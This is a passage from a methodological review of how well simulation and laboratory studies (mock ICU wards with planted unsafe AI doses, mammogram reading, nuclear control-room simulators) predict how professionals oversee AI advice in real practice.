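| Time per patient | About 80 seconds | About 5.4 minutes |
| Advice | A working system's own doses | Doses written by the researchers |
| Taking part | In person or by video call | In person only |
| What researchers recorded | Doses, time and opinions | Also gaze, requests for help, decisions to stop the AI and responses to the nurse |

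An hour of a doctor's time produced about 21 decisions on the laptop and six in the ward. Having fewer decisions is most limiting for studying the rarest and most important events. Each doctor in the ward met only two unsafe recommendations, so a doctor's rejection rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The ward results can show how a group of doctors responds to dangerous advice, but they can hardly identify which doctors are careless.

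In the simulated ward, the researchers could observe behaviour that a laptop study would have to ask about. Junior doctors requested help 70% of the time and senior doctors 28% of the time, much as one might expect on a real ward. Asking doctors what they think is a poor substitute for observing them, because in both studies their ratings of how useful the explanations were did not match what they did. The behaviour in question was following the advice in the laptop study and looking at the explanations in the ward study.

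The comparison doesn't show that the room made doctors more careful, because the laptop study had no deliberately unsafe advice and its doctors saw the AI's doses before they prescribed anything. In the ward, doctors committed to a dose first. This order makes the AI's influence easy to measure, but it may also have made doctors more willing to disagree with the AI. If a hospital's system shows its advice as soon as the doctor opens the chart, the 83% could be too high. Researchers could test this by showing half the doctors the advice first.

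### Newer studies with an AI's own mistakes

Researchers have since studied how doctors respond to an AI model's own mistakes rather than planted ones. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six written cases online, with advice from a working model. The model did well on past patients overall but worse on complicated ones, and the researchers chose complicated cases for the study.

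To judge the decisions, five intensive care specialists rated every available treatment for each patient from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help), without seeing the AI's output. The treatments with the highest rating counted as optimal. Always following the AI's recommendation would have meant choosing an optimal treatment 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw the recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 47.1% without AI.

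The physicians achieved this partly by adjusting poor advice, for example by keeping the recommended fluid and changing the vasopressor, and the adjusted plans were often optimal. A question about whether they would stop the AI would have missed these adjustments. The physicians chose exactly the recommended treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without AI, and the increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. The finding about adjustment is less certain than the main result because it comes from a secondary analysis of only six patients, and good and poor advice were given for different patients.

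Doctors distinguished good advice from bad much less well in Sivaraman and colleagues' study than in the Imperial team's. One likely reason is that the errors in the Imperial team's bad advice were extreme, though the two studies also differed in setting and in what they asked doctors to do.

A doctor can agree with a wrong AI without relying on it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. A commercial AI assistant showed the doctor possible diagnoses in about half the consultations and ran out of the doctor's sight in the rest.

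When doctors saw a wrong diagnosis from the assistant, they gave the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time. When the assistant's wrong diagnosis was hidden, they still gave it 38.8% of the time, so much of the agreement came from cases that were hard for both doctors and AI. The difference of 17 percentage points may reflect reliance on the assistant, but it was not statistically significant. Overall, doctors included the correct diagnosis among their three guesses 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which made the assistant.

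This hidden comparison helps interpret other studies. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% of the time when it did not. Some of that gap may exist because the children the AI got wrong were harder to diagnose.

### Checking a planted error

An AI's own mistakes are realistic, but researchers cannot choose their severity or timing. So to study a particular danger, such as a tenfold overdose, they still need to plant an error.

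How hard the planted error is to spot can largely determine the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors catch 98% of absurd errors, 60% of moderate ones and 5% of very subtle ones. If a real system's errors are 10% absurd, 60% moderate and 30% very subtle, doctors will catch about 47% of them. In a study that plants only absurd errors, they will catch 98%. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that they used deliberately extreme advice, and say they wanted a lower bound on how often doctors follow dangerous advice. Their figures are useful as a lower bound because, if 17% of extreme errors get through, a larger share of borderline ones probably will.

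An error can also be too well hidden. If a dose is wrong only because of a heart condition that appears nowhere in the chart, no doctor in the study has a good reason to reject it. Researchers who count accepting that dose as overreliance are blaming the doctor for information the researchers left out.

Clinicians from outside the team should rate how much harm each recommendation would do and, separately, how likely a working AI would be to make it, without knowing which recommendations are planted. The Imperial specialists also judged the scenarios credible, but the papers give a figure only for the safety labels. A team with ratings like those of the five sepsis specialists could plant one error rated 1 and another rated 3, then report how often doctors reject each.

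Raters can miss subtle errors too. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study in which surgeons rated language models' answers about complex heart operations before and after seeing answers written by experts. They changed 7.57% of their ratings from favourable to unfavourable and only 2.59% the other way. Raters of planted errors should judge each recommendation first without a reference answer and then with one. If many change their minds, the error may be too subtle for a participant to catch in five minutes.

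Researchers often misjudge how hard their own cases are. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, another study of AI and sepsis, many participants found cases straightforward that the researchers had selected for their complexity. Doctors in a pilot study should first work through the full task without knowing that it contains errors. If nobody catches an error, the researchers can tell the same doctors that one recommendation is wrong and give them unlimited time to find it. If they then find it, the error is difficult but fair. If they still can't, the case probably lacks the information they need.

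A small pilot can rule out only the worst problems. If all 12 doctors in a pilot notice an error, the true share of doctors who would notice it could still be as low as 74%.

It also helps to keep one bad recommendation from discrediting everything on the screen. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an emergency care experiment in which 35 clinicians saw displays with two recommendations each, one about a blood transfusion and one about brain surgery. Nine of the 12 recommendations were correct and three were deliberately wrong. Because the number of wrong recommendations was odd, at least one appeared beside a correct one, and a clinician who accepted or rejected both would be wrong about one of them.

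After the last case, and before revealing anything, the interviewer should ask what the doctor thought of the AI and what the study was about, and only then whether the doctor suspected that someone had planted errors, and from which patient onwards. Asking about planted errors first invites people to claim that they knew, as may have happened in the drone study with the supposed computer pilot. The Imperial researchers told the doctors afterwards that the advice was synthetic, but do not report asking whether they had guessed.

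A doctor who suspected the AI was faulty behaved as the researchers hoped, but one who suspected a test of vigilance may have checked every dose more carefully than at work. Excluding the latter group would create another bias, because the most attentive doctors are also the most likely to notice a pattern. It is better to report the results with and without the doctors who suspected a test, and to analyze the first unsafe case separately, since it comes before most participants have a reason to suspect anything.

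### Without real harm or legal liability

Doctors in the mock ward could not harm a patient or be sued, which could bias the results in either direction. A doctor may examine a mannequin less carefully than a person and so miss more errors. On the other hand, a doctor in the simulation can stop the AI with one word, while a doctor on a real ward might have to justify overruling a system the hospital had approved. Asking for senior help is also easier in the simulation because nobody has to wake a colleague.

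Professional habit is the best reason to trust the simulation despite this. Doctors have examined patients and checked doses thousands of times, and probably don't consider each time whether a mistake could end their career. The difference between junior and senior doctors in asking for help suggests that some habits did carry over into the mock ward. Habit is less reassuring for AI advice, because many doctors have had little chance to form habits for dealing with it.

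Being observed may replace some of the accountability that a simulation lacks. One physician in the American sepsis study wrote of the AI, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision". In the Imperial study, two researchers observed the doctors, one while playing the nurse and the other while recording their answers. But being watched for an hour might make doctors more careful than legal liability does on an ordinary night shift.

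Evidence from real care is reassuring but indirect. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, which the researchers call compelling evidence against direct copying. But this result doesn't show what doctors would do with dangerous advice, because the doctors and the chatbot may have mostly agreed.

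Researchers can't introduce real liability, but they can vary accountability. They could tell half the doctors to expect a meeting after the session where they must defend each decision to a senior colleague, and then hold that meeting. If these doctors reject many more unsafe recommendations than the other half, or many more safe ones, results from sessions without consequences are a poor guide to how doctors behave on the ward. If the two groups behave alike, that would support the argument from habit, though a meeting is much less serious than a court case.

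### Deceiving doctors about the AI

The Imperial doctors consented to a study of an AI system that did not exist. They heard about successful tests, but no such tests had been done on the advice they saw. An ethics review approved the study. The justification for the deception is that the doctors would have treated the study as an exam if they had known that colleagues wrote the advice and made a third of it dangerous.

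The false description gave doctors a reason to trust the AI, so the study measures whether they reject bad advice from a system with a good reputation. This suits the study's question, since hospitals would presumably introduce only systems with some such reputation. Admitting that nobody had tested the system on new patients made the description less misleading and may have put careful doctors on their guard.

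Deception can harm participants even when the patient is simulated. A doctor who accepts a lethal dose may leave ashamed, or be less willing to trust a good system later. Festor's team told every doctor the truth afterwards so that the fake advice would not affect their view of real AI. A good debriefing would also tell doctors who accepted an unsafe dose that others did the same, and let them withdraw their data. Researchers who recruit from one hospital have to ask participants to keep the deception secret, since they could alert colleagues who have yet to take part.

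Some studies can avoid the deception. Sivaraman's team showed physicians a real model's advice, so it did not need a fictitious AI. Researchers who must plant errors can truthfully warn participants that the advice may be wrong, as the Dutch team did with its lay participants. The warning will probably make people more vigilant, but many real systems also carry such a warning.

Such studies may become harder to run if planted errors become a normal part of training. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, recommends training clinicians in simulations with intentionally wrong AI advice. This training may well make them better at catching mistakes, but doctors who have had it will expect planted errors whenever a simulation includes AI.

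## Mammogram reading in the laboratory and in the clinic

Nobody knows how the intensive care doctors would have responded to the same dangerous advice on a real ward. In breast screening, researchers can compare experiments with real work more closely. A radiologist looks at mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The clinic keeps the images and the decision, so researchers can later show the radiologist the same images again and compare the two decisions.

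Studies of mammogram reading usually compare sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom a reader recalls for further tests, and specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the reader does not recall.

### The same readers and the same images

Gur and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, compared how nine experienced radiologists read mammograms in the laboratory and in the clinic. In the laboratory, each radiologist read mammograms they had once read in the clinic, mixed with a common set that none of the nine had seen. Both sets were enriched, meaning they contained more abnormal cases than ordinary screening does. The researchers then compared the recall recommendations made in the laboratory with the original clinical ones.

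On average, the radiologists performed better in the clinic than in the laboratory (p = .035). They also differed less from one another in the clinic (p < .01). The laboratory experiment had very high physical fidelity and face validity, because the images were authentic and the readers were doing their own job, but it still underestimated how well they performed in the clinic and overestimated how much they varied.

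Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) point out in *Screening Mammography* that the clinical readings in the 2008 study included computer-aided diagnosis, software that marks suspicious areas, while the laboratory readings did not. This may be part of the explanation. Readers in a laboratory also know that no woman will be called back and that nobody is tracking their recall rate. Without that shared pressure, each reader may settle on a different threshold for recall, which would explain the wider spread.

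Soh and her co-workers tried to remove such differences in information, and their results tended in the opposite direction. Ten expert readers from the public screening programme in New South Wales, Australia, each re-read 200 examinations that they had reported in the previous five years. Five read them twice, once at their usual workplace and once in a laboratory, with the woman's earlier mammograms available. The other five read them in the laboratory without the earlier images. Overall accuracy tended to be higher in the tests than in the clinic, and the difference was significant in four of the 15 individual comparisons. Sensitivity seemed to rise, though not significantly, and specificity hardly changed.

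The researchers' choice of cases could have produced this result by itself. They designed each set to contain ten cancers that the reader had caught and ten that the same reader had missed, although five sets ended up with fewer missed ones. In a complete set, the reader's clinical sensitivity was therefore 50%. If the reader catches nine of the first ten again and three of the ten missed earlier, sensitivity rises to 60% with no change in skill or care. When five other experts read one of the complete sets, they caught a median of 70% of its cancers. The original reader had probably missed some of that set's cancers through bad luck, which is unlikely to recur on the same cases.

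Whether individual decisions matched is a separate matter. Soh and colleagues measured it with Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W, and described the agreement between clinic and test as acceptable. For two sets of ratings,

W = (1 + r) / 2,

where r is the rank correlation between them. A W of 0.5 therefore means no relationship at all, and the reported values look less impressive as correlations.

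| Comparison | W | r |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic and test at the usual workplace, with earlier images | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Clinic and laboratory test, with earlier images | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Clinic and laboratory test, without earlier images | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Two laboratory tests under identical conditions | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The last row is the fairest standard, because no experiment could reproduce a radiologist's clinical decisions more closely than the radiologist would on a second reading. Experts who read the same set twice in the same laboratory reached a correlation of only 0.54, so much of the mismatch between clinic and test comes from readers' ordinary inconsistency.

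Moving from workplace to laboratory made no noticeable difference in this study. *Radiologist Self-training* reports a similar result with larger numbers. It compares 325 readings of test sets at workshops with 237 readings of the same sets at radiologists' own workplaces, and finds no significant overall difference in performance. The workshop group had slightly more experience, but a large effect of the setting would probably have shown up.

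Leaving out the earlier images made more difference. According to *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection*, most previous studies found that earlier mammograms improve specificity and leave sensitivity unchanged. This makes sense because a suspicious spot is less worrying if it has looked the same for six years. A researcher with a limited budget should therefore obtain the earlier images before trying to reproduce the clinic's furniture.

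### When half the cases have cancer

Test sets also contain a higher proportion of cancers than screening does. About seven women in 1,000 have cancer in a typical screening programme, compared with about 100 in 1,000 in the Australian test sets and 500 in 1,000 in some experiments. Researchers raise the proportion because they would otherwise need about 7,000 examinations to show a radiologist 50 cancers.

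Suppose that a reader has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%. *Automated Breast Image Classification Using Features from Its Discrete Cosine Transform* gives similar figures for American screening, 84.1% and 90.4%. If a share p of the women have cancer, the chance that a recalled woman has it is

0.85p / (0.85p + 0.10(1 − p)).

This is 0.425 / 0.475, or 89%, when p is 50%, and about 4% when p is 0.5%. Among 1,000 women in the second population, the reader recalls about four of the five with cancer and about 100 of the 995 without it.

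The reader's skill is the same in both settings, but nearly every suspicion is justified in the experiment and nearly every one is a false alarm in the clinic. Each false alarm frightens a woman and makes more work for colleagues. Before the radiologist sees the image, the odds of cancer are 1 to 1 in the experiment and 1 to 199 in the clinic, so a radiologist who wanted to be equally sure before recalling anyone would need evidence 199 times as strong in the clinic. Radiologists don't raise their threshold nearly that much, because missing a cancer is much worse than a needless recall, but raising it somewhat would be sensible.

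Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) looked for this shift in the clinic in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*. Over nine months, they added 100 examinations with fictitious names to the routine work of a Boston hospital. Half showed cancer. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case. The additions raised the share of women with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after the last insertion, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory in about three hours.

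The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader. False alarms were somewhat more common in the laboratory (27%, compared with 20% in the clinic), but the difference was not significant.

Evans and colleagues attribute the misses to the rarity of cancer, but acknowledge that the setting also changed. A lower threshold for recall accounts for only part of the improvement. If the radiologists had become more willing to recall women but no better at telling cancers from normal tissue, misses should have fallen from 30% to about 23% as false alarms rose from 20% to 27%. Both versions of the signal detection formula used earlier for doctors' decisions give this figure. The further drop to 12%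 could be chance, since there were only 50 cancers, each read once in the clinic. It could also mean that people search more thoroughly when they know that cancers are common or that they are in an experiment.

The researchers could not distinguish between these explanations. They couldn't raise the share of cancer cases in a real clinic to 50% without everyone noticing, and a laboratory study at the natural rate would require thousands of normal images.

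#### Studies that found no effect

Experiments that vary the share of abnormal cases within the laboratory hold the setting constant, but they don't get down to the rates found in real screening. One by Gur's group found that prevalence did not change the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen abnormal case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. The group reanalysed the data in *The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (2007). According to Evans and her co-authors, the reanalysis found that readers' confidence ratings had changed in a way that fits a shift in threshold.

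These two findings are compatible. If a reader becomes more suspicious of every image by the same amount, the order of the images stays the same and so does the AUC, but the reader recalls more of them. Researchers may therefore be able to use an enriched set to learn which of two displays makes cancers easier to see, but they can't use one to learn how many women a radiologist will recall.

A test in Spain hints at how far the threshold may move. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, Molins, Macià and colleagues (2008) gave 28 readers 200 mammograms, 30 of them with cancer. Average sensitivity was 84%, the same as in American screening, but specificity was 64%, compared with 90% in American screening. The countries, readers and definitions of a positive reading also differed, so the case mix is only one possible reason for the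 lower specificity.

Diagnostic Imaging describes an experiment in which telling radiologists what to expect left their interpretations essentially unchanged, although a commentator there questioned how widely the result applied. Being told that cancers are common may also have less effect than finding one in every second case.

Behaviour can also drift within a session. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* reanalyses six enriched studies. Readers sped up by 9% to 23% during a session, and in the long sessions with chest and bone images they became less likely to find abnormalities or less likely to raise false alarms. The shorter mammography sessions, with 27 or 50 cases, showed no such change in accuracy. The same seems to be true of real screening. In a large randomised UK study described by Health Imaging, Taylor-Phillips and her colleagues found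 that accuracy did not fall as readers worked through their day. Changing the case order so that the two readers of a batch were fresh at different points did not help.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Most laboratory research on AI in radiology uses enriched test sets. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, found a median of 5.5 readers per data set. In one chest X-ray study it covered, 118 of the 169 images showed nodules, and in another, 75 of the 421 images came from patients with visible lung cancer. Even the second proportion, 18%, is far higher than a screening radiologist sees.

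In an often-cited 2023 experiment on wrong suggestions, a German team led by Thomas Dratsch showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suspicion category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

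That effect is very large, and experience only partly protected the radiologists. But radiologists also disagree about these categories without AI, so the suggestion did not cause every mistake. A wrong category also does not always change the decision about the woman, since two neighbouring categories can both lead to recall. After the practice cases, three in ten suggestions were deliberately wrong, which was frequent enough for an attentive reader to become suspicious.

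Case mix affects reliance in a way that is easy to overlook. Take an AI system with the same 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity as the reader above:

| | Half the women have cancer | 0.5% have cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that the AI flags: share with cancer | 89% | 4% |
| Examinations that the AI does not flag: share with cancer | 14% | About 0.08%, or 1 in 1,200 |

In the enriched set, a radiologist should usually accept a flag but still search carefully when there isn't one, because one unflagged examination in seven contains a cancer. In the clinic, a radiologist should reject most flags, and an unflagged examination almost never contains a cancer, so the likely danger is that radiologists stop searching unflagged images. In an experiment with 50% cancers, they frequently encounter cancers that the AI missed, which reminds them to keep searching. Such an experiment may therefore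 overestimate how readily radiologists in the clinic accept a false flag and underestimate how often they overlook a cancer that the AI missed.

More recent laboratory work has used working systems. In a 2025 experiment by Jessie Gommers and colleagues, 12 screening radiologists read 150 examinations, half of them with cancer. AI support raised the average AUC from 0.93 to 0.97, and eye tracking showed that readers spent more time looking at the areas with lesions. This is good evidence that the system can direct attention to the right place. The experiment provides little evidence about cancers the system fails to flag, because a system this accurate misses too few cancers in a set of 150 examinations to analyse.

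### What the screening trials measured

Trials in real screening programs have the natural mix of cases and real consequences. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each examination, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the system rated each examination's risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read most examinations, and two read those with the highest risk.

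In results published in 2025, AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI, and required 44% fewer readings. The investigators followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Results published in 2026 showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. By the trial's standard, this showed that AI-supported screening was no worse, but not that it reduced interval cancers.

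These are the right outcomes for a hospital deciding whether to adopt this way of working, but they don't show how a radiologist responds to a wrong suggestion. Radiologists may have found the extra cancers because of the marks, because high-risk examinations were read twice, or because they looked harder at women whom the system had rated as high-risk. The last possibility is a prevalence effect inside the clinic, since sorting women by risk creates a small set enriched with cancers, and the radiologist knows it. The large remainder contains even fewer cancers than ordinary screening does, so a single reader there might become less watchful.

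A German project called PRAIM came closer to recording individual responses. It followed about 460,000 women in the national screening programme, and radiologists could choose whether to use the AI software. The cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with the software and 5.7 without, but this comparison is weaker than a randomised one because the radiologists chose. It would be useful to copy the software's alert, which prompted radiologists to look again when they had judged an examination normal but the AI had rated it highly suspicious. Radiologists received about 4,000 alerts and accepted about 1,100 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

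The radiologists rejected nearly three in four alerts. With so few cancers among the women, most alerts were probably false, so the rejection rate doesn't necessarily show excessive distrust. The rate also can't be compared with the German laboratory figures, because these alerts appeared only after a radiologist had decided and only where the AI disagreed, whereas Dratsch's radiologists saw a suggestion with every image.

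| Outcome | Laboratory study | Screening trial | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | Depends on the case mix that the researcher chose | Measures the whole workflow | No |
| Sensitivity | One reader on selected images | Usually readers, AI and discussion between colleagues combined | Only if the trial also reports single readers |
| Reading time | Without interruptions or other duties | With both | The direction of a change, perhaps |
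| Change of decision after a wrong suggestion | Yes, if readers decide before and after seeing it | Only if the software stores the first decision | Yes, if both use the same sequence |

### Absolute and relative validity

An experiment has absolute validity if it produces the same values as clinical practice, for example the same 70% sensitivity. It has relative validity if it gets the direction of a difference or the ranking right, even if the values are wrong. If every reader's sensitivity is ten percentage points higher in the laboratory than in the clinic, the experiment has no absolute validity but can still show which of two displays is better.

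Mammogram experiments have shown poor absolute validity. Gur's radiologists did worse in the laboratory than in the clinic, while the Boston radiologists missed fewer than half as many cancers in the laboratory as in the clinic. Because the error has gone in both directions, researchers can't correct for it by a standard amount. A laboratory finding that readers accept, say, 80% of an AI's wrong suggestions is no basis for predicting how many harmful recalls or missed cancers there would be in a screening programme.

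Relative validity has to be judged separately for each kind of comparison. Laboratory test sets rank individual readers poorly. Among American radiologists, sensitivity on test sets with fewer cancers correlated only moderately with sensitivity in practice (0.46, 95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.69), and specificity correlated weakly (0.24). With 30 cancers in the set, the correlations were close to zero. A hospital that used such a test to decide who may read alone with an AI would often choose the wrong people. Gur's readers also varied more in the laboratory than in the clinic, so some of the differences between them existed only in the laboratory.

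Comparisons between conditions look more promising. AI support improved detection in both the 2025 experiment and the Swedish trial, and mammography readers' accuracy held steady over time in both short test sessions and British clinics. Neither match is a very demanding test of the laboratory tasks. The Swedish trial changed the number of readers along with the software, and the laboratory sessions may have shown no decline only because they were too short to tire anyone.

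No clinical result on wrong AI suggestions exists yet to compare with the laboratory one, but the Boston method could supply it. The inserted cases belonged to fictitious patients, and the researchers blocked the reports from becoming official, so a planted error in such a case would not directly harm anyone. Radiologists who had consented could receive a few of these cases a month, some with a false flag and some with a cancer that the AI appeared to have missed, and later read the same cases with the same suggestions in a laboratory. If false flags misled them more often than missing flags in both places, the laboratory would have relative validity for that comparison, even if the percentages differed. The study would be slow, because 100 inserted cases took nine months and gave each radiologist only about eight. The planted errors would also have to be rare enough that the radiologists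 didn't lose confidence in the AI while reading real patients' mammograms.

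## What more realism adds and what it costs

Few researchers can compare participants' work in an experiment with their real work, as the mammogram researchers did. Most have to decide how realistic to make an experiment without knowing how much the added realism will change their results. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Purpose | Participants | Fidelity | Source of the AI | Validation check | Conclusion supported | Main gap |
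|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, first study | Explore how people experience human control | 7 health professionals | Some functional, little physical | Researchers' rules | Two realism ratings after the solo round | People dislike an agent they cannot overrule and lack time for its explanations | No realism ratings of work with the agents |
| Triage, second study | Test measures of human control | 21 lay people | Much the same | Revised rules | Believability ratings for each agent | Some of the measures do not work | No professionals, and one agent was less believable |
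| Fire in a grid world | Test an agent that hands over moral decisions | 72 people, mostly young graduates | Functional, with low stakes | Formulas based on a survey | Firefighters named the important features | These participants intervened more when told the consequences | No reported trial by firefighters |
| Robot in a cardboard building | Compare joystick driving with suggested destinations | 4 lay operators, 26 lay viewers, 1 expert viewer | Functional, little physical | Working program with 22 rules | Expert interview | Faults in the design | The expert never operated the robot |
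| Planned military task | Decide what a task needs | 12 military experts, 11 researchers | None yet | None yet | Two surveys | What these experts want | Nothing built to test |
| Robot dog in virtual reality | Prepare soldiers to discuss values | 8 soldiers | Physical and some functional | Simulated robot | Soldiers' comments | Requirements for the next design | No record of how well soldiers intervened |
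| Drone crew | Compare an AI pilot with human pilots | 30 teams | Functional and psychological for teamwork, not equipment | Working model | Task analysis, expert opinion, known-groups comparison | How teams coordinate with this pilot | No Predator crews |
| Robot in tunnels | Compare levels of experience | 27 research staff and students | Functional until the participant helps | Recorded behaviour | Known-groups comparison, field runs | Experienced users of this simulator help more usefully | Five experienced people, one chance to help per tunnel |
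| Mock intensive care ward | See whether doctors stop dangerous advice | 38 doctors | High physical, limited functional | Doses written by researchers | Specialists judged the safety labels | Doctors stop most extreme errors | Subtle errors and real wards |
| Mammogram reading | Compare laboratory and clinic | 6 to 14 radiologists per study | High physical | No planted AI advice | Same readers or images in the clinic | Some comparisons between conditions, but not absolute rates | Wrong AI suggestions in the clinic |

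Physical fidelity is a poor guide to how much a study can show. The drone simulation looks much less like its workplace than the virtual-reality mission does, but its records of who told whom what, and when, support firmer conclusions about teamwork. When researchers asked professionals about realism, they mostly asked about the task without AI, although they wanted to draw conclusions about working with the AI.

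Most of these projects used a single version of the task, so they can't show what a more realistic version would have changed. The drone researchers compared talking with typing, and the Australian mammogram researchers left out the earlier images for some readers, but each comparison changed only one feature.

### Nuclear operators and students on simplified simulators

Idaho National Laboratory in the United States and Chosun University in South Korea have varied both the complexity of a whole simulator and the experience of the people using it. Their studies of nuclear power plant operation can show how a simpler task and less experienced participants affect errors and workload, but not how people rely on AI, because no AI teammate takes part.

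The laboratory's simulator, Rancor, is a much simplified model of a nuclear plant that runs on a laptop. One person operates it with a mouse and follows paper procedures. The Compact Nuclear Simulator (CNS), built by a Korean research institute, has more systems, more screens and more complicated procedures than Rancor. A full-scope simulator copies an entire control room, where licensed operators work as a crew.

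The researchers want to estimate how often operators make mistakes. Trained operators seldom make any, so this requires many observations, but full-scope simulators are expensive and licensed operators are hard to recruit. *Studying Control Room Operations on a Shoestring Budget* presents Rancor as a complement to full-scope simulators, not a replacement.

In *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER) Demonstration*, Park, Boring and colleagues (2022) compared 20 professional operators, 19 of them currently licensed, with 20 nuclear engineering students. After two or three hours of training on Rancor, each person completed three normal scenarios, such as starting up the reactor, and three with a fault, such as a failed pump.

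| Measure on Rancor | Students | Operators | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating (higher means heavier) | 4.15 | 3.12 | .001 |
| Self-rated awareness of the situation | 18.2 | 20.2 | .027 |
| Errors per 1,000 tasks | 9 | 6 | .046 |
| Seconds per task | 5.1 | 4.8 | .148 |
| Actions on the interface per task | 0.36 | 0.36 | .727 |

Even a laptop game can therefore reveal some effects of professional experience. Eye tracking also showed that, in normal scenarios, operators concentrated on the core temperature, while students kept looking at the control rods and power settings as well.

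The difference in errors is less certain than its p-value of .046 suggests. The same report lists a correlation of only 0.134 across all participants as significant, which is possible if the analysis counted 240 scenario runs but not if it counted 40 people. If the researchers also treated the runs as independent when they compared errors, the difference might not be significant with people as the unit of analysis.

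#### From Rancor to a fuller simulator

In *Comparison of Error Rate Depending on Operator Expertise and Simulator Complexity*, Yang, Park and colleagues (2023) added results from the CNS, bringing the total to 36 operators and 36 students. They report that students made significantly more errors on the CNS than on Rancor, while operators' error rates did not differ significantly between the two simulators.

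Error counts from the same research programme lead to a different conclusion. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) reports the number of errors and opportunities for error in each kind of task. The last two rows below show total errors divided by total opportunities.

| Errors per 1,000 tasks | Students | Operators | Students' rate divided by operators' |
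|---|---|---|---|
| Rancor, as reported in 2023 | 9.5 | 5.9 | 1.6 |
| CNS, as reported in 2023 | 16.8 | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| Rancor, from the 2024 counts | 9.4 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| CNS, from the 2024 counts | 9.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

By the second calculation, students did equally well on both simulators and operators did better on the fuller one. The 2023 rates may be averages over scenarios, which would give an error in a short scenario more weight than an error in a long one. In an earlier paper, *Experimental Analysis of the Effects of Simulator Complexity on Human Performance*, Yang, Park and colleagues (2021) reported a third result, that operators made significantly more errors on the CNS. All three publications apparently draw on the same 36 operators, 20 of whom used Rancor and 16 the CNS.

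It is therefore unclear how a fuller simulator affects operators' error rates. But in both calculations in the table, the gap between students and operators is about twice as wide on the CNS. A wider gap would be expected if the fuller simulator gives professionals more opportunity to use what they know. Complexity may not be the only reason, because the participants and scenarios also differed between the two simulators.

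#### A similar error rate with different errors

The 2024 report also includes licensed crews in full-scope simulators, who made 189 errors in about 32,000 tasks, or 5.9 per 1,000, close to the 6.5 for operators on Rancor. From these totals alone, a researcher might conclude that Rancor reproduces a real control room's error rate.

The groups made different kinds of errors. Omissions, such as skipping a step, made up 69% of the full-scope crews' errors, compared with 30% for operators on Rancor and 5% for students. On tasks that required continuous adjustment, such as cooling the reactor with bypass valves, operators on Rancor made 15 errors in 43 attempts, while full-scope crews made 29 in 556.

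About 44% of the crews' errors happened when people gave each other instructions or contacted other departments. Nobody can make these errors on Rancor or the CNS, where one person works alone. The 44% is approximate because the figures for instructions come from older analogue control rooms and most of the others from digital ones. Of the 22 kinds of task in the full-scope data, Park and colleagues could study 12 on Rancor and 16 on the CNS. Adding a second person might make Rancor more realistic than any improvement to its graphics would.

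Rancor looks better as a way to study what makes tasks harder. Park, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework to Integrate Human Reliability Data Obtained from Different Sources*, scored procedural steps for complexity, using features such as the number of actions and the amount of information they require. As the score rose from 4 to 5, the modelled chance of error rose from about 0.2 to 0.5 in the full-scope simulator and from about 0.2 to 0.6 on Rancor. The two simulators also gave similar patterns for wrong actions alone, but not for omissions. The researchers compared the curves by eye, so this is only tentative evidence of relative validity.

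### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "the same"

A researcher who hopes to replace professionals with students, or a full hospital ward with a task on a laptop, wants to show that the replacement makes little difference. A non-significant result can't show this, because a small or noisy study may miss even a large difference.

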